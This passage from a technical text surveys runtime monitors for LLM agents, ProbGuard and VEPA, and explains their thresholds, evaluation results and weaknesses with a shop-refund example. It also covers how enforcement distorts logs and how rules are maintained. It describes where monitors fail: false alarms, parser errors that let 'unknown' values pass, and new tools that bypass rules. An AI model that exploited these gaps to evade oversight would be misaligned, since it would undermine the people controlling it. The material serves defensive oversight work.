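*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses logs to predict violations. It tries to intervene earlier than a check at the call, which acts at the last possible moment. Experts choose yes-or-no questions that describe a situation, such as whether the stove is on, and define which situations are unsafe. The program turns recorded runs into sequences of these situations and counts how often each follows another. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe from a given point onwards, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

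For the refund log, let the situation be the set of V, L and C that have occurred, and let a refund be unsafe if any of them is missing. Without smoothing, the eight runs give these probabilities:

| Events so far | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| V | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| L | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| V and L | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| C and only one of V and L | 0 |
| V, L and C | 1 |

With θ = 0.5, the monitor would intervene in runs 7 and 8 just before the refund. It would miss run 4, in which the probability is still 0.83 before the unconfirmed refund. With θ = 0.6, it would also intervene in runs 3 and 6, which begin with L and then follow the policy. With θ = 0.9, it would intervene at the start of every run.

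The zeros in the table each rest on one run, and they would condemn the permitted run V C L R M after its second event. ProbGuard reduces this problem by adding 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If n of the N recorded transitions from a situation lead to a particular next one, and k next situations are possible, the estimate is

(n + 1) / (N + k).

After V and C, the log contains one continuation, a refund. If L, R and M are all possible, the estimated probability of a refund is (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 0.5 instead of 1.

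ProbGuard uses a rule supplied by people and learns only the agent's habits from the log. Its predictions are based on those habits, so there is no need to determine whether a regularity is intended.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current situation and the predicted risk:

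| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent gave a much better balance between safety and task completion than stopping it at any threshold. At θ = 0.5, for example, stopping the agent left more unsafe runs and fewer completed tasks than warning it did.

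They also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software doesn't use a language model. It warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. As with Cho and colleagues' monitor, the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. At θ = 0.7, the threshold that gave the 38.7-second warning, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in all the safe scenarios. At θ = 0.5, it did so in 75% of them. Only θ = 0.3 caused no false alarms. The warnings then came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second ahead.

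Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. ProbGuard would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks to estimate the probabilities of staying safe to within 0.1 of the true ones with 95% confidence. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen questions capture everything relevant about the past. ProbGuard doesn't update its probabilities during use, so a new model or prompt can make them wrong.

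### VEPA: rules that change with feedback

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for keeping the rules up to date. A language model proposes changes, and ordinary code determines which ones can take effect.

VEPA represents each action as a typed event, a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The values come from fixed lists. A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse the action. For the shop, one rule could refuse any refund whose authorization field lacks a confirmation. If no active rule matches an event, VEPA leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a language model acting as a judge.

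The system starts without any rules. After each batch of events, it receives the correct decisions for some of them and updates its rules:

1. It separates the labelled events that the current rules handle correctly from those that they get wrong or don't cover.
2. A language model reads examples of both and proposes edits. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge redundant rules.
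3. A program rejects the edited rules if they use invalid fields or values, or if two of them conflict.
4. The program scores the remaining candidates and keeps those that offer the best trade-offs. The language model then edits one of these, and the cycle continues for up to 30 proposals.

Two rules conflict if they lead to opposite decisions and some possible event matches both. Suppose one of the shop's rules allows small refunds and another refuses unconfirmed ones. A small, unconfirmed refund matches both. Because every field has a finite list of values, the program can find such an event even if it has never occurred. It returns the event to the language model, which might then limit the first rule to confirmed refunds.

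VEPA gives each candidate two scores, because a change that repairs one mistake may cause another. One score measures how well the candidate handles the events that the old rules got wrong, and the other measures how well it preserves the decisions that they got right. Both run from 0 to 1. VEPA drops a candidate if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. From the rest, it selects the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate with 0.95 for repairs and 0.70 for preservation would lose to one with 0.80 and 0.85, because 0.80 is higher than 0.70.

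### When a rule gains authority

A rule that passes these checks may still fit only a few examples by chance, so VEPA keeps it inactive at first. Among the labelled events that match the rule's conditions, VEPA counts the number that support its decision, s, and the number that contradict it, c. It initially treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so after these events the error rate has the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + s). VEPA activates the rule when the median of this distribution is at most 5%, and deactivates it if later contradictions push the median above 5%.

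With s supporting events and no contradictions, the median is 1 − 2^(−1/(s + 1)), which first falls below 5% at s = 13. Getting below 5% takes about 32 supporting events if there is one contradiction and about 51 if there are two. If the language model rewrites a rule, VEPA recalculates the rule's evidence from all the stored events that match the new conditions.

This threshold is lenient. After 13 supporting events and no contradictions, the probability that the error rate exceeds 5% is still 0.95¹⁴ = 0.49. VEPA would need 58 supporting events to bring that probability down to 5%. The events that suggested a rule also count towards its activation, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest using only later events for a stricter test.

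A rule's authority also depends on the labels. In the refund log, the only event that would match "refuse unconfirmed refunds" is the refund in run 4, which the shop labelled good, so VEPA would count it as a contradiction of the rule. If the shop kept labelling unconfirmed refunds as good whenever the right person got the right amount, the rule would never become active, even though the shop intends it to apply.

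### VEPA's results

Nguyen and colleagues used three benchmarks of recorded agent runs: ASSEBench-Safety (1,476 examples), ASSEBench-Security (817) and ATBench (1,000). They compared VEPA with a language model without memory, two guardrails that store their experience as text (AGrail and LiSA), and two older algorithms that learn explicit rules (Hoeffding Tree and RIPPER). Each method made decisions on a new batch, then received the labels for half of it. The score is the average of the F1 for allowed events and the F1 for refused events.

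VEPA finished with 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, which was 0.02 and 0.09 above the best competitor. On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, the results were:

| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% of all labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10% corrupted labels, all on prompt injections | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

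When the corrupted labels were concentrated on prompt injections (attacks hidden in text that the agent reads), the best competitor scored 0.81, close behind VEPA. When VEPA received labels for only 5% of the events, it still scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best competitor. Its updates also reversed fewer of the decisions that every method had previously got right, 3.8% compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other adaptive methods.

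These scores cover only events that matched one of VEPA's active rules. All methods were scored on the same events, but selecting them this way may favour VEPA. By the last round, the active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. VEPA also ranked first in a test on all events, in which a language model decided the events that no active rule matched.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested VEPA with parts removed, counting every event without a decision as an error. Removing the program that rejects invalid and conflicting rules lowered the final score by 0.13. Removing the evidence threshold, so that every valid rule took effect immediately, lowered it by only 0.03.

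VEPA's guarantees apply only after a language model, called the parser, has turned the raw action into a typed event. The same typed event always gets the same decision under the same rules, but if the parser records a confirmation that never happened, VEPA consistently makes the wrong decision. The parser writes "unknown" when it can't establish a value. A rule that allows refunds if the customer's answer is "not in {refused}" therefore also allows them when the answer is "unknown", unless the rule's author explicitly excludes that value.

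Like AutoSpec, VEPA has no temporal operators, so it could express ¬R W V only through a field that records earlier identity checks. The language model can't add a field when a new risk requires one.

### Why enforcement hides the evidence against a rule

Enforcing a rule changes the log. Suppose the shop mistakenly enforces "V before L", although its policy allows the lookup (L) before or after the identity check (V). In the refund log, the rule has confidence 4/7. Once the harness blocks every lookup that comes before an identity check, each new run that contains a lookup satisfies the rule, so its confidence in the new runs is 1.00. A miner that reads these runs would rank the rule above all three policy rules in the original log, and more runs collected this way would only reinforce the mistake.

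Darbari and colleagues call such a change endogenous drift, a change in the data caused by the system's own earlier decisions. The experiments with VEPA don't measure this effect because they used recorded runs, where a refusal couldn't alter what the agent did next, and benchmarks that supplied the correct decision even for refused actions. In a real shop, a refused refund has no outcome, so somebody has to judge whether the refund would have been right.

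The harness therefore needs to log every refused attempt as a separate event, with its arguments, the rule and the rule's version. Suppose it refuses 40 refunds in a month for lack of a confirmation, and reviewers find that 30 of those customers had confirmed in words the program missed. The confidence of ¬R W C among the executed refunds is 1.00, even though three quarters of the refusals were wrong.

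The log should also record when a person overrides a refusal, and why. If a supervisor allows 30 refunds and the log records only R, a miner will count them as violations by the agent. If the log also includes the supervisor's reasons, the same 30 runs may show that the rule is missing an exception. A single override is still weak evidence, like any single approval.

Counting refusals is not enough to estimate errors. *Persona Guardrail* points out that a block rate, or a disagreement between an old and a new policy, only identifies cases worth checking. In that study, reviewers also check a sample of cases where the guardrail and a stronger model agree, since both may be wrong. For the shop, this means reading some executed refunds as well as the refused ones.

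If a violation would do little harm, the shop can stop enforcing the rule in a small random share of runs. For "V before L", those runs would show how often the agent still looks up the order first and whether anything goes wrong. For identity checks before refunds, the shop should run this experiment only with simulated tools.

### After a change of model, prompt or tools

Accepted rules should stay in force when the shop switches to a new model, because what the shop wants hasn't changed. Predictions need replacing, because they describe the old model's behavior. The shop would have to collect new runs for a monitor like ProbGuard and check its false alarms again. It should also test the accepted rules on the new model's runs, since the program may miss more confirmations if the new model phrases its questions differently.

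If the shop deletes the prompt's instruction to ask for confirmation, either the policy has changed or somebody has made a mistake. The harness can't distinguish these cases, so the policy owner should review any rule whose recorded reason refers to the deleted text.

Adding new tools is the change most likely to disable a rule without anyone noticing, for example when separate tools for full and partial refunds replace R. Tracking the rule's support would reveal this. If 30% of runs normally contain a refund, the probability of seeing none in 20 independent runs is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. A sudden drop to zero is therefore good evidence that the event's name or the agent's work has changed.

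A stricter safeguard is to block any tool not yet assigned to an event. AWS allows a call only if some policy permits it, so a tool without such a policy can't run. This keeps an unknown refund tool from bypassing the identity check, but it also blocks harmless new tools until someone reviews them.

When several things change at once, looking at each measurement separately may not reveal the cause. Darbari and colleagues give an abstract example that applies to the shop. Suppose one fault makes refusals and complaints either both rise or both stay normal, with equal probability, while another makes only refusals or only complaints rise, each equally likely. Refusals rise half of the time under either fault, and so do complaints, so the faults can be distinguished only by looking at both measurements together.

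### Mining again and retiring rules

The shop should mine again after it adds a tool, changes its policy or sees an unexplained shift in refusals, overrides or support. *Persona Guardrail* uses similar triggers, but they only start an investigation and never change an active policy automatically. The shop should label each new run with its model, prompt, tool and rule versions so that the miner can analyse each version separately. If runs from different versions are mixed, a rule that always holds for the new model but rarely for the old one may look like a rule that a single agent follows about half of the time.

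A new rule should be tested on different runs from the ones that suggested it. *Persona Guardrail* keeps the two sets apart and puts related conversations and near-duplicates in the same set. This grouping would also keep copies of one agent's cheat from being counted as independent confirmation.

A rule may still be needed even if it hasn't blocked anything for months. The agent may have stopped attempting the violation, the harness may make it impossible, or the event the rule checks for may have a new name. The policy owner can use the recorded reason for the rule to decide whether to keep it. They can withdraw a rule based on a law that no longer applies, but a rule that guards against paying impostors should remain even if no impostor has appeared this year.

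Before retiring a rule, the team can return it to log-only mode, in which the harness records violations but no longer blocks them. The policy owner can then see whether violations recur and whether anyone objects to them. If the rule protects against rare but serious harm, a month without incident is weak evidence that it can be safely removed, so the team should test its removal in a simulation where that harm can occur.
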